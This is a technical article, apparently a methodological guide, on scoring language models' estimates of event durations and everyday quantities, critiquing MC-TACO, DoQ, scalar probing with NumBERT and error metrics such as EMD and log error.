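A program that rejects every candidate answer gets 17.4% of the test questions fully right, so those questions have no likely candidates. A program that accepts every candidate gets 12.1% fully right, so those questions have no unlikely ones. When a question has no likely candidates, calculating recall would require dividing by zero, so the scorer needs a special rule. Since rejecting everything earns the same F1 as exact match, the original scorer must give full marks to a model that accepts nothing on such a question. A new scorer that gives zero marks instead could lower a model's F1 by up to 17 points. Scoring the two constant answers first and comparing the results with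 the table will expose this mistake.

Unit normalization rewrites each time expression in its most natural unit before the model processes it, so "30 months" becomes "2.5 years". Without it, BERT may not treat the two as the same length of time. It raised F1 by 3.8 points and exact match by 3.1 points. It can't help with the chairman example, because 1 hour and 9 hours are already in the same unit.

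BERT with unit normalization scored 27 points lower on exact match than on F1, whereas the human expert scored only 11 points lower. Zhou and colleagues took this as a possible sign that the systems judged each candidate by its wording and had no single idea of how long the event lasts. A person who thinks a speech takes between ten minutes and two hours can apply that range to every candidate. But the gap is weak evidence, because it also depends on the system's accuracy. A perfect system has no gap, and a system that always answers "likely" has a gap of 38 points.

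Duration questions allow a more direct check. If a model accepts both 30 minutes and 9 hours as the length of the same speech, it should also accept 1 hour. A tester can sort each question's candidates by length and count the questions on which the model accepts a shorter and a longer duration but rejects one in between.

The human score comes from one person, who saw the candidates one at a time. That person answered only 100 questions, so the exact-match score of 75.8 has a sampling error of about 8 points in either direction. On the same questions, BERT with unit normalization scored 72 F1 and 45 exact match, slightly better than on the full test set.

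### What "likely" and "unlikely" leave out

A model that accepts 9 hours as the length of the chairman's speech gets the same penalty as one that accepts 9 years. If the reference answer is 1 hour, 9 hours is about one order of magnitude too long and 9 years is about five, so an error measured on a log scale would distinguish them.

The choice of scoring measure can change which model ranks first. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, tested six open models on 3,434 questions whose answers are dates or durations. Most of the questions require calculation or reading a table. Llama-3.3-70B gave the most answers that matched the reference exactly, but some of its wrong answers were very far off, and Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest percentage error.

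MC-TACO also contains few borderline values, because all four workers had to agree. People would disagree about whether a two-hour speech is likely, so that candidate would probably drop out. Duration questions kept an average of 9.4 candidates out of a possible 20, although some of the others may have been invalid. The score therefore measures how well a model handles clear cases, and the same model would probably do worse on durations picked at random.

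Many of the wrong candidates are also far from any right answer. Zhou and colleagues swapped units using lists that turn seconds into hours, weeks or years, and minutes into days, months or centuries. Even the smallest swap, between days and months, changes the duration by a factor of about 30. Changing the number and keeping the unit, as with 1 hour and 9 hours, produces harder candidates. A tester can group the wrong candidates by their distance from the nearest right one to see how much of a score comes from easy rejections.

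The chairman question is also unclear about what to time. Saying the quoted words takes a few seconds, so "twenty seconds" is a sensible answer if the question is about that remark, but the workers presumably imagined a whole speech. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (Bao and Srikumar, 2026) cites this item as a subjective question for which the benchmark requires an objective duration. The criticism is only partly fair, since MC-TACO accepts several durations, but a model that reads the sentence literally would still be marked wrong. Reading the model's explanations for its rejected answers will usually reveal such cases.

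Bao and Srikumar's own benchmark tests felt duration, which has no correct value in minutes. It has 6,684 pairs of short stories about events that take equally long, and the task is to choose which event felt longer. In one pair, a character spends an evening either doing chores or watching a ceiling fan. On a hand-edited set of such pairs, people chose the empty evening as feeling longer to the character 70% of the time, and the 14 models averaged 84%. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reproduced every effect that the 60 human participants showed, usually more strongly. A model could do well on this benchmark without knowing how long an evening lasts.

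### Why one model can have several MC-TACO scores

Two 2023 papers report very different zero-shot results for GPT-4 on MC-TACO. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports an F1 of 35.9 and an exact match of 28.5, while *TimeBench* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 80.0. That score is presumably also an F1, because *TimeBench* lists the human score as 87.1, which is the F1 of Zhou and colleagues' expert.

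The prompt probably explains much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues showed GPT-4 all the candidates at once and let it write one or more answers. A chat model that gets an ordinary question with a list of options may name only the best one, which gives low recall and an exact match of zero whenever two or more candidates are likely. When Qiu and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, exact match rose to 50.2 and F1 to 65.3, as one would expect if the examples made clear that several answers could be right. The F1 scores may also be defined differently, because Qiu and colleagues say they calculated theirs over all question–answer pairs instead of averaging over questions.

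A tester can recognise this fault by counting how many candidates the model accepts per question and comparing the number with the reference labels. Precision far above recall is another sign. Asking about each candidate in a separate prompt avoids the problem, and the human expert also worked this way.

Chu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on DurationQA, a dataset with only duration questions. GPT-4 scored 59.2 and people scored 80.8. This gap of about 22 points is three times the gap on MC-TACO, which is another reason not to treat an overall MC-TACO score as a measure of how well a model knows durations.

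### Prompting with altered answers

The most recent published MC-TACO scores seem to be those in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (Kim and Hwang, 2025). The method has a model judge a changed version of a candidate answer before it judges the original. If the candidate is that something has existed for 1 year, the model might first write the alternative "centuries", judge that, and then judge "1 year" given both answers. This is meant to make the model less likely to accept "1 year" if it has judged "centuries" plausible, since the two answers are incompatible.

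Kim and Hwang presented each candidate as a separate yes-or-no question, with three worked examples in the prompt.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy on single candidates | F1 | "Inconsistency" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 77.7 | 69.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, altered answers | 78.7 | 81.7 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, standard | 85.2 | 81.8 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, altered answers | 89.4 | 87.6 | 37.0 |
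| GPT-4o-mini, standard | 76.0 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, altered answers | 87.8 | 85.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 79.7 | 70.9 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o, altered answers | 90.4 | 88.8 | 35.0 |

In the last column, Kim and Hwang count a question as inconsistent if the model gets at least one of its candidates wrong. On MC-TACO the inconsistency score is the percentage of questions that fail exact match, so an inconsistency of 35.0 means an exact match of about 65. A model can count as inconsistent without contradicting itself, for example if it always answers that speeches last nine hours.

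GPT-4o's 88.8 in the F1 column may not be comparable with the human 87.1, because it apparently comes from pooling the single candidates. When Kim and Hwang used the original MC-TACO scoring, GPT-4o with altered answers got an F1 of 80.2 and an exact match of 66.2, both below the human expert's 87.1 and 75.8.

In that original setting, GPT-4o also reached an exact match of 65.6 when it saw all the candidates together and reasoned step by step. The 0.6-point difference is far too small to be meaningful, because Kim and Hwang tested GPT-4o on only 1,000 test instances to save money. If an instance is one candidate, as their figure of 9,442 for the whole test set implies, that is about 140 questions, and the sampling error on exact match is roughly 8 points either way.

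The method also shows the model more examples, because each worked question comes with several candidates. Kim and Hwang tested the effect of this with Llama-3-8B. Ordinary step-by-step prompting gave an inconsistency of 63.4 with 3 example candidates and 60.0 with 12. Their own method, with 11, gave 57.7. More than half of its improvement over the 3-candidate prompt could therefore come from the extra examples.

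Their appendix reproduces an MC-TACO question that can't be answered by common sense alone. The context gives the years in which Dürer's parents died, and the question is when Dürer died. A model can use common sense to rule out "40 seconds later" and "360 years later", but it has to remember the date to know that "April 6, 1528" is correct.

### Running the test on a current model

There seem to be no published MC-TACO scores for the leading models of 2026. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are far behind them, so the gap between GPT-4o and the human expert doesn't show what models can do now. The closest recent evidence is from TimeDial, in which the model chooses plausible time expressions to fill a gap in a conversation. In November 2026, *When 1+1 ≠ 2* reported 92.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 85.9% for GPT-5 Nano, both small models from 2025. Chu and colleagues list a human score of 97.8% on TimeDial.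 A high MC-TACO score today would be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public since 2019 and a model may have memorised them.

Anyone who wants to fill this gap can get the data and the scoring program from the official GitHub repository. Another version is in lm-evaluation-harness, a program that runs many benchmarks with the same commands. The harness treats each candidate answer as a separate document and shuffles them. According to this version's notes on GitHub, *MC Taco*, limiting the number of documents cuts off some of a question's candidates and gives misleading results.

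The error can be large. A random tenth of the test set contains, on average, less than one candidate per question. A model that labels 90% of single candidates correctly would then score close to 90% on exact match, though it might score nearer 50% on complete questions. A tester can save money safely by sampling whole questions and checking that each has as many candidates in the results as in the original file.

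### Collecting new duration data

Checking candidates by hand is expensive, so Nair, Sankar and Pal (2025) tried to automate the work in *TComQA*. They fine-tuned one model on MC-TACO to write questions about time and another to answer them, then applied both to chat summaries and news to produce 17,000 question–answer pairs in the same five categories. Crowd workers checked 30 answers per category and approved 77% for duration, 72% for frequency, and about 90% for typical time and ordering. Such data may be useful for training, but a test set with a quarter of its reference answers wrong could not rank good models.

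Their experiments also show that automatic scoring of free-form answers can rank the worse model first. One measure compared the vector representations of the model's answer and the reference answer, and experts judged the same answers by hand. On duration, BERT's answers had an average similarity of 0.66, and the experts accepted 57% of them. Llama 2's had a similarity of only 0.37, but the experts accepted 90%. For durations, it is safer to convert both answers to seconds and compare the numbers.

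*Chronocept* (Goel, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) replaces yes-or-no labels with curves. For each of 1,778 short texts, two annotators described how likely the text was to be valid at different times after publication. Three numbers define each curve: the position of its peak, its width and its lopsidedness. Time is on a logarithmic scale, so minutes and decades fit on the same axis. The curves keep the borderline region that MC-TACO discards. But a language model wrote the texts, and the curves describe how long a statement stays valid, which can be quite different from how long an event lasts.

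### How long will the author stay?

The newest duration dataset, from October 2026, comes from *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). It contains 4,312 tweets, each with a picture and a US city as the location. The model has to estimate how long the tweet's author will stay in that city after posting: up to 24 hours, 1 to 30 days, or more than 30 days. A picture from an airport suggests that the author is leaving, and a home-cooked dinner suggests that the author lives there. The researchers removed tweets that state a duration. All the tweets come from a collection about COVID-19, so many of the users were at home in lockdown.

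Crowd workers and language models labelled the tweets and agreed on only 36% of them. In the largest group of disagreements, the workers chose the shortest stay and the models chose the longest. Yu and colleagues explain that workers often judged the length of a visit to a particular place, such as a church, when the question was about the city. They resolved each conflict by looking at the reason for it. In the disagreements they tabulate, they adopted the models' label 269 times and the workers' 28 times, and discarded the rest.

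The score is a weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, weighted by how common each label is. GLM-4V scored highest, at 0.86, with worked examples and a separate step for describing the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and Grok 4 scored 0.82 in the same setting. The crowd workers' labels scored 0.37.

The human score is low largely because the final labels so often followed the models' labels, so it doesn't show that models understand durations better than people do. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were also among the four models whose labels went into the reference answers, so their scores partly measure agreement with their own labels. GLM-4V didn't contribute labels, but it may tend to answer like the models that did.

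Yu and colleagues don't report a trivial baseline, such as the score for always giving the most common label. About 70% of the tweets have the label "more than 30 days", so always giving that label has a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82 for that label. The weighted average over the three labels is then 0.7 × 0.82, or about 0.58. The crowd workers scored well below this, at 0.37, as did Claude 3 Haiku, at 0.46 at best, and the best fine-tuned combination of a text model and an image model, at 0.24. A classifier trained on this data should at least learn to give the most common label, so a score of 0.24 suggests a fault in the training or the scoring. The models that reason before answering scored between 0.62 and 0.86, which is above the baseline, but by a smaller margin than they beat the crowd workers.

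## Building reference values from web text

Scoring a model's estimate of a dog's mass requires a reference value, but no reference book lists the masses, lengths and prices of all everyday things. Elazar and colleagues tried to fill this gap with numbers from web pages. Their collection, Distributions over Quantities (DoQ), keeps all the values that occur near a word, so it gives a spread of masses for "dog" as well as a median. Other researchers have since used DoQ as a source of reference answers, though it contains many errors.

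### From web pages to distributions

A program searched billions of English web pages for measurements using a small grammar, a set of rules for how numbers and units combine. It used a table of each unit's dimension and how to convert it, putting all lengths in metres and all temperatures in kelvins. An acre-foot, for example, is a unit of volume equal to 1,233.48 cubic metres. The ten dimensions are time of day, currency, length, area, volume, mass, temperature, duration, speed and voltage.

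The grammar needs an explicit unit, so it extracts nothing from "New York was a scorching 110". It parses "17 C" as 17 coulombs, and DoQ doesn't cover electric charge. Such cases reduce the amount of data but add no wrong values.

The program then collected the nouns, verbs and adjectives near each measurement, along with short phrases such as "race car". It used three windows: the same sentence, within 10 words, and within 3 words. A narrower window finds fewer values but links them to the right word more often. For each adjective, the program also stored the noun it modifies, so a user can compare fast cars with cars in general.

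Next, the program dropped every sentence that contained "not", "no", "without", "neither" or "nor". Otherwise, a sentence saying that a car is not 50 cm long would count as evidence that cars are 50 cm long. Finally, the program pooled the values for each word and dimension into one distribution.

One source sentence describes a Bordeaux barrique as an oak barrel with a capacity of 225 litres. The program converts this to 0.225 cubic metres and correctly adds it to the volumes for "oak barrel". When the window is the whole sentence, the program also adds the value to the volumes for "capacity", because it never checks whether a measurement describes a nearby word. Elazar and colleagues chose this simple method deliberately and relied on the amount of data to outweigh the mistakes.

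DoQ has 122,588,381 combinations of a word or phrase with a dimension, and 96% of them involve nouns. Most are too rare to be useful, since 86% occur five times or fewer. Only 358,798, or 0.3%, occur more than 1,000 times. "Dog" with mass and "dog" with length count as two combinations, so some later papers overcount when they describe these as 350,000 words.

### What human raters thought of the medians

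Elazar and colleagues checked 1,271 medians by asking three raters whether the range around each one, such as 10–100 km/h for a car, fitted the object. They took the majority answer.

| Raters | Mass | Length | Speed | Currency | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 61% | 79% | 77% | 58% | 69% |
| United States | – | – | – | 76% | – |

The currency result depended on where the raters lived. The Indian raters said a suit could not cost between $1,000 and $10,000, while the American raters all said it could. The overall figure of 69% uses the Indian ratings for currency. With the American ratings, it would be about 73%, assuming the four dimensions had similar numbers of items.

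This test is lenient because the top of each range is ten times the bottom, yet 31% of the ranges failed it. If the raters were right, the answers of a model that always gave the true value would conflict with DoQ's ranges on roughly three items in ten, and on four in ten for mass. Testers who use these ranges as reference answers therefore can't expect a good model to score near 100%, and small differences between good models may reflect errors in DoQ.

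The check covers only four of the ten dimensions, and only the medians, so it doesn't show whether the spread for "dog" resembles the real spread among dogs. Elazar and colleagues also give no trivial baseline, such as the share of vehicles, animals and activities for which raters would accept 10–100 km/h.

A second check tested how well the program ordered adjectives. To decide whether "freezing" is colder than "cold", the program compared the two words' temperatures for each noun that both modify, and took a majority vote across those nouns. It got 89% of 47 pairs right when the pairs covered a whole scale, from "freezing" to "hot", and all its errors were between words on the same side of the scale. On 21 pairs taken only from one side or the other, it got 75% right. The samples are small, but the result suggests that web measurements separate large differences better than small ones.

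### Tons of alfalfa and very hot countries

The most common error in DoQ is probably assigning an object a measurement that belongs to something else in the sentence. Elazar and colleagues list several examples. Peanuts got a mass of 828,000 tons from a sentence about annual production, Everest got a length of nine miles from a sentence about seeing it "from nine miles away", and cars got a volume of under 2 litres from a sentence about engine sizes. DoQ also contains speeds for books. A tester can look for such errors by comparing the medians from the whole-sentence window and the three-word window. If they differ by a factor of ten or more, at least one is wrong.

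Alfalfa shows a different fault, which a narrower window can't remove. DoQ puts its mass in tons because people write about alfalfa harvests, not single plants, which weigh grams. The same problem probably affects other goods that people buy or grow in bulk, such as rice and sand, so the tester has to decide what counts as one unit before looking up its mass.

When a word has several senses, its distribution mixes them. Baseball bats are about 1 metre long and cricket bats at most 956 mm, and DoQ has good values for both "baseball bat" and "cricket bat". Its distribution for "bat" alone combines these with measurements of the animal and, apparently, distances that bats flew. The median of such a mixture may not describe any of the senses. A plot of the distribution often shows the problem as a second peak, but not here, because all three kinds of bat have similar lengths.

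Elazar and colleagues found the temperature errors by comparing DoQ with measured averages. DoQ's averages for US states are too extreme, and its averages for countries are consistently too high. Its hottest countries are Turkey, at 58.8 °C, and Libya, at 57.7 °C, far above any country's real average. People write more about heatwaves than about ordinary days, a form of reporting bias, and cooking temperatures in turkey recipes may have raised Turkey's figure. DoQ's monthly temperatures follow the northern seasons because most of the English-language pages come from the northern hemisphere.

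Reporting bias affects even the sentences that Elazar and colleagues present as correct extractions. In their examples, New York City reached 21 °C on a Christmas Eve, a storm with winds of 155 mph was the strongest of its year, and a cheque for $2,000 was the biggest of a player's career. Each measurement is matched to the right word, but writers mentioned it because it was unusual.

### Training a probe on DoQ

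In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) used DoQ to test whether language models represent the sizes of things. In this task, which they called scalar probing, a probe predicts the masses, lengths or prices that DoQ lists for an object.

Zhang and colleagues first sorted DoQ's values into 12 buckets by rounding each value's base-10 logarithm to the nearest whole number from −2 to 9. Masses are in grams, so a 20 kg dog has a logarithm of 4.3 and goes into bucket 4, which runs from about 3.2 to 32 kg. A 40 kg dog goes into bucket 5. The share of an object's values in each bucket gives the distribution that the probe should predict. They used only objects with more than 100 values, which left 76,424 objects for mass, 212,277 for price and 244,517 for length.

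They compared four sources of representations:

- Word2vec gives each word the same vector in every sentence.
- ELMo and BERT represent a word in its context, so the researchers put each object into a sentence such as "The dog is heavy."
- NumBERT is a version of BERT that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch on text with all numbers in scientific notation. For example, 314.1 became the digits 3141, a marker and the exponent 2.

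NumBERT was based on the idea that models learn the sizes of objects from numbers that occur near their names. *How heavy is an elephant?*, a Stanford AI Lab article about the study, cites a web page that gives the weight of African elephants as 5,000 to 14,000 pounds. Separating the exponent from the rest of the number may help a model connect "elephant" with thousands of pounds.

The language models were frozen, meaning their parameters stayed fixed while the probe trained. The probe was linear, so it could only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the representation. This makes it less likely that the probe itself learned about mass, though with 76,424 objects it doesn't rule that out.

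Zhang and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. The distribution probe predicts a probability for each of the 12 buckets and learns from the whole distribution in DoQ. The median probe predicts one number and learns from the logarithm of the object's median. For both, accuracy is the share of objects whose top predicted bucket matches the fullest bucket in DoQ.

| Probe and representation | Length | Mass | Price | Animal mass |
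|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate baseline | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Distribution probe, Word2vec | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Distribution probe, ELMo | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Distribution probe, BERT | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Distribution probe, NumBERT | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Median probe, Word2vec | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Median probe, ELMo | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
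| Median probe, BERT | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Median probe, NumBERT | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Loose ceiling | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | – |

The aggregate baseline predicts the same distribution for every test object, pooled from all training objects. ELMo's representations raised accuracy on length from 0.24 to 0.43, so they contain some information about how long things are.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the ceiling as the accuracy of drawing one value at random from an object's distribution. For length it is 0.57 because, on average, 57% of an object's values lie in its fullest bucket. A model that always predicted the fullest bucket would score 1, so 0.57 isn't a true upper limit. ELMo's score is a little over half of the way from the baseline to 0.57, but only a quarter of the way to 1.

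The accuracy gain on animals is smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues concluded that training on a narrow domain significantly improves the predictions, since "crane" among animals can only mean the bird. ELMo's accuracy rose from 0.36 on all masses to 0.43 on animals, but the baseline's doubled from 0.15 to 0.30, so ELMo's lead shrank from 21 points to 13. The 519 animals are also too few to rank ELMo, NumBERT and BERT, which scored 0.43, 0.42 and 0.41.

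### The median probe does better on human labels

On DoQ the median probe rarely beat the baseline, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that a probe needs the full distribution. But the scoring puts the median probe at a disadvantage, because the probe learns to predict the median while the score depends on the fullest bucket. These can differ for a word with two senses. "Runner", for example, has one peak for the length of a carpet or table runner and another for the distance of a race, so its median may lie between them.

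The order reversed when the researchers applied the same probes, without further training, to the cleaned VerbPhysics items. They compared the objects in each pair by predicted median or, for the distribution probe, by top bucket.

| Representation | Distribution probe | Median probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| ELMo | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| NumBERT | 0.54 | 0.76 |

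Always giving the most common label scores 0.57 on this test set, and every distribution probe scored lower. The buckets are a likely reason. A 190 kg lion and a 40 kg wolf both belong in bucket 5, so a program that compares only buckets will treat them as equal. The median probe can separate them because it predicts a number on a continuous scale. With NumBERT it scored 0.77, within a point of DoQ's own medians.

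The median probe was also more accurate on Amazon product prices. With NumBERT, the median probe scored 0.27 and the distribution probe 0.18. Zhang and colleagues used narrower buckets for this test, each covering a factor of four. These two tests use labels and prices from outside DoQ, so they are better evidence about everyday quantities than the test on DoQ itself. A tester who only wants a typical value can reasonably train on medians.

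### Squared error and earth mover's distance

Accuracy depends only on the bucket predicted as most likely, so Zhang and colleagues also used two scores that compare whole distributions. For both, 0 is the best score.

Mean squared error (MSE) compares the distributions bucket by bucket. If pᵢ is the predicted share in bucket i, qᵢ is the reference share and there are n buckets, then

MSE = [(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²] / n.

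Earth mover's distance (EMD), also called Wasserstein distance, treats the prediction as piles of earth. It is the least work needed to turn them into the reference distribution, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it moves. For buckets in a row there is a short way to calculate it, which SciPy's *wasserstein_distance*, the manual page for a widely used Python function, gives in its general form. Add up the shares from the first bucket to the current one, for the prediction (Pᵢ) and for the reference (Qᵢ), then sum the differences:

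EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + … + |Pₙ − Qₙ|.

Suppose all the reference values for a cat lie between 1 and 10 kg. One model puts all cats in the next bucket, and another puts them two buckets away.

| | 1–10 kg | 10–100 kg | 100–1,000 kg | MSE | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Near miss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Far miss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |

The squared differences add up to 2 for both misses, and dividing by the three buckets gives 0.67 for each. The running totals are 1, 1, 1 for the reference, 0, 1, 1 for the near miss and 0, 0, 1 for the far miss, so the EMD is 1 for the near miss and 2 for the far miss. Since each bucket covers one order of magnitude, the EMD is the average number of orders of magnitude that the prediction has to move to match the reference. This makes it better for measurement estimates, where saying a cat weighs as much as a dog is a smaller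 mistake than saying it weighs as much as a horse.

The largest possible MSE with 12 buckets is 2/12, or 0.17, so a score of 0.02 looks better than it is. MSE also penalises single estimates. Suppose 57% of an object's values lie in one bucket and the rest are split evenly between its two neighbours. A single estimate in the right bucket still has an MSE of (0.43² + 0.215² + 0.215²)/12, or about 0.023, close to the aggregate baseline's 0.027 for length. MSE is therefore a poor way to compare a model that gives one number with a model that gives a distribution.

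Zhang and colleagues also call MSE the Cramér–von Mises distance, which could mislead anyone who reimplements the test. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) defines the Cramér distance using running totals rather than single buckets. It belongs to the same family as EMD but squares the differences, according to *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026). In the cat example, the Cramér distance would be 1 for the near miss and 2 for the far miss, so it does separate them.

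### How the score changed the ranking

Which representation came first depended on the score. These are the results of the distribution probe, where lower is better.

| Representation | Length MSE | Length EMD | Mass MSE | Mass EMD | Price MSE | Price EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate baseline | 0.027 | 0.077 | 0.026 | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.057 |
| ELMo | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.021 | 0.061 | 0.016 | 0.051 |
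| BERT | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.062 | 0.017 | 0.054 |
| NumBERT | 0.021 | 0.052 | 0.021 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.051 |

NumBERT had the best EMD for length and mass and tied with ELMo for price. On the other two scores, it tied with or did slightly worse than ELMo, and its accuracy was also a little below BERT's on all three dimensions. Zhang and colleagues considered EMD the most robust of the three scores but advised reporting all of them.

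The published EMD values don't behave like earth mover's distances. The full results from Zhang and colleagues give the median probe an EMD of exactly 0.072 for length with all four representations, although its accuracy varies from 0.12 to 0.24. Its EMD is always 0.077 for mass and always 0.087 for price. If the EMD values were correct, they would mean that NumBERT missed as often as the others but by less, which is what scientific notation should achieve.

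A programming mistake would produce these numbers. SciPy's function needs the positions of the buckets as values and their shares as weights. If a tester passes only the shares, the function treats them as values and gives each the same weight. It then compares the largest share in one distribution with the largest in the other, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, regardless of which buckets they belong to.

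The median probe puts everything in one bucket, so with that mistake its sorted shares are a single 1 and eleven 0s. If the fullest reference bucket has share h, the largest shares differ by 1 − h and the other eleven differ by another 1 − h in total, so the average difference over the 12 buckets is (1 − h)/6. The average of h is the loose ceiling, which is 0.570 for length, 0.537 for mass and 0.476 for price, so the expected results are 0.072, 0.077 and 0.087. These match the published values to three decimals, so the code very probably contained this mistake or an equivalent one.

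If Zhang and colleagues scored the distribution probe in the same way, NumBERT's lead means only that its predictions were about as concentrated as the distributions in DoQ. It doesn't show that NumBERT missed by less. The evidence for NumBERT is then mostly its transfer to VerbPhysics and Amazon prices, where it also had the highest accuracy of the representations tested.

The cat example is a quick test for this fault. A correct function returns 1 for the near miss and 2 for the far miss, while the faulty call returns 0 for both.

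### What later studies found

In 2023, Thawani and colleagues tested scientific notation on a different task. They fine-tuned BERT to fill in numbers missing from sentences and measured how often it got the power of ten right. Scientific notation lowered this share from 63.6% to 52.5% on financial news but raised it from 68.0% to 71.1% on scientific articles. The comparison with NumBERT isn't exact, because NumBERT was trained with the notation from the start and their model only during fine-tuning. Still, the results suggest that the notation alone doesn't reliably help.

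*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* later applied linear probes to much larger models and recovered the size of written numbers with a median error of about 2.3% on artificial questions and 19% on scientific papers. These probes test whether a model encodes the size of a number in its input, which is easier than encoding the size of an object given only its name.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers to continue. Before the model wrote anything, a probe could predict the power of ten of its next number more than 90% of the time. Like scalar probing, their method treats the power of ten as a choice among classes, but it also predicts the value within the chosen class. This avoids the ties that hurt the distribution probe on VerbPhysics. Because the probe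 predicts the model's own output, it could score perfectly even if all the model's numbers were wrong.

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), researchers went beyond probing by changing a model's representations. They found directions in these representations that predict the number the model gives for a property such as a person's year of birth. Moving a representation along such a direction changed the model's answer. It often changed answers about other numeric properties too, so some directions may stand for large or small numbers in general.

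### When to measure or annotate instead

Web-derived values are good enough for detecting answers that are off by several orders of magnitude. Stanford AI Lab mentions a search system that misreads a page and reports a building as 19 miles high instead of 19 metres. Even a rough distribution of building heights is enough to detect this error. For this purpose, a tester should choose common nouns with one sense, require at least a few hundred values for each, and drop any word whose distribution has two peaks.

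Reference values built from web text, such as those in DoQ, are a poor choice for testing whether a model has overcome reporting bias. Language models are trained on the same kind of text, so a model that estimates alfalfa's weight in tons will agree with DoQ and score higher than one that gives a more realistic weight.

They are also too coarse for models that are already close to the truth. *Real-Time Indoor Object SLAM with LLM-Enhanced Priors* (2025), a study of mapping software for robots, compared a language model's estimates of the dimensions of household objects with human-labelled sizes. The average error was 31% for one set of 27 object types and 35% for another set of 222. An estimate that is 35% too high is only 0.13 orders of magnitude off, so ranges that span a factor of ten would hardly distinguish this model from a better one. Measured values can also be wrong, and some labels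 in the same study overstated the thickness of thin objects such as paper and notebooks.

If the values must come from text, someone should check what each number describes. *Wiki-Quantities and Wiki-Measurements* (2025) provides Wikipedia sentences in which each quantity is linked to the thing and the property it measures, which would rule out Everest's nine miles. But one correctly labelled sentence is still a weak basis for a test item, because a sensible answer can differ from the reference answer even in its dimension. *Masked Measurement Prediction* (2021) includes a sentence about a boat's centerboard with the number and unit removed. The original sentence gave the centerboard's mass, about 386 kg, but the human participants and the model all guessed a length.

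Official statistics are a better source for quantities that agencies already survey. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) takes reference distributions from ten US datasets on subjects such as income, health, household finances and spending. In the datasets that contain individual people, each person is weighted by how many people in the population they represent, which corrects for groups that the survey reaches too often or too rarely. Web pages have no such correction. The models tested did poorly overall, but many of the questions, such as how diabetes rates vary with age, go beyond what most people know. The answers also hold only for the United States.

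Human annotation is the right choice when the test is about what people in a given population consider normal, such as a reasonable price for a suit, and the raters belong to that population. It can't replace measurement when people share a mistaken belief, because the raters can then agree and all be wrong. For example, according to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), people overestimate how long the pharaohs reigned because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt.

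Anyone who still wants to use DoQ can estimate its error rate for their own items by looking up 100 of them in a reliable source. If 69 of DoQ's ranges contain the true value, the share for all their items is probably between 60% and 78%. To look up an item, the tester also has to define it exactly. "Dog, mass" has to become something like "adult pet dog, mass in kilograms", and a price needs a country and a year.

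## Scoring a single number by absolute, percentage and logarithmic error

When a model gives a number, the tester has to choose how to measure its error against the reference answer. Common measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders, for example when the models estimate the masses of an egg, a cat and a car.

| | True mass | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 0.05 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.05 kg |
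| Cat | 4 kg | 40 kg | 4 kg |
| Car | 1,500 kg | 1,500 kg | 1,000 kg |

Model A gives the correct mass for the car but ten times the correct mass for the egg and the cat. Model B gives the correct masses for the egg and the cat but underestimates the car's mass by a third. B's estimates seem better overall, but their mean absolute error, one of the most widely used scores, is almost 14 times as large as A's.

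### The formulas and the example scores

In these formulas, x is the estimate, y is the reference answer, and the mean or median runs over all items.

- Mean absolute error: MAE = mean of |x − y|
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √(mean of (x − y)²)
- Median absolute error: MdAE = median of |x − y|
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = 100% × mean of |x − y| / y
- Median absolute percentage error: MdAPE = 100% × median of |x − y| / y
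- Log mean absolute error: LMAE = mean of |log₁₀ x − log₁₀ y|
- Exponent accuracy: E-Acc = share of items for which ⌊log₁₀ x⌋ = ⌊log₁₀ y⌋
- Fermi score = mean of max(0, 1 − |log₁₀ x − log₁₀ y| / 3)
- Log error capped at 5: MAE@5 = mean of min(|log₁₀ x − log₁₀ y|, 5)

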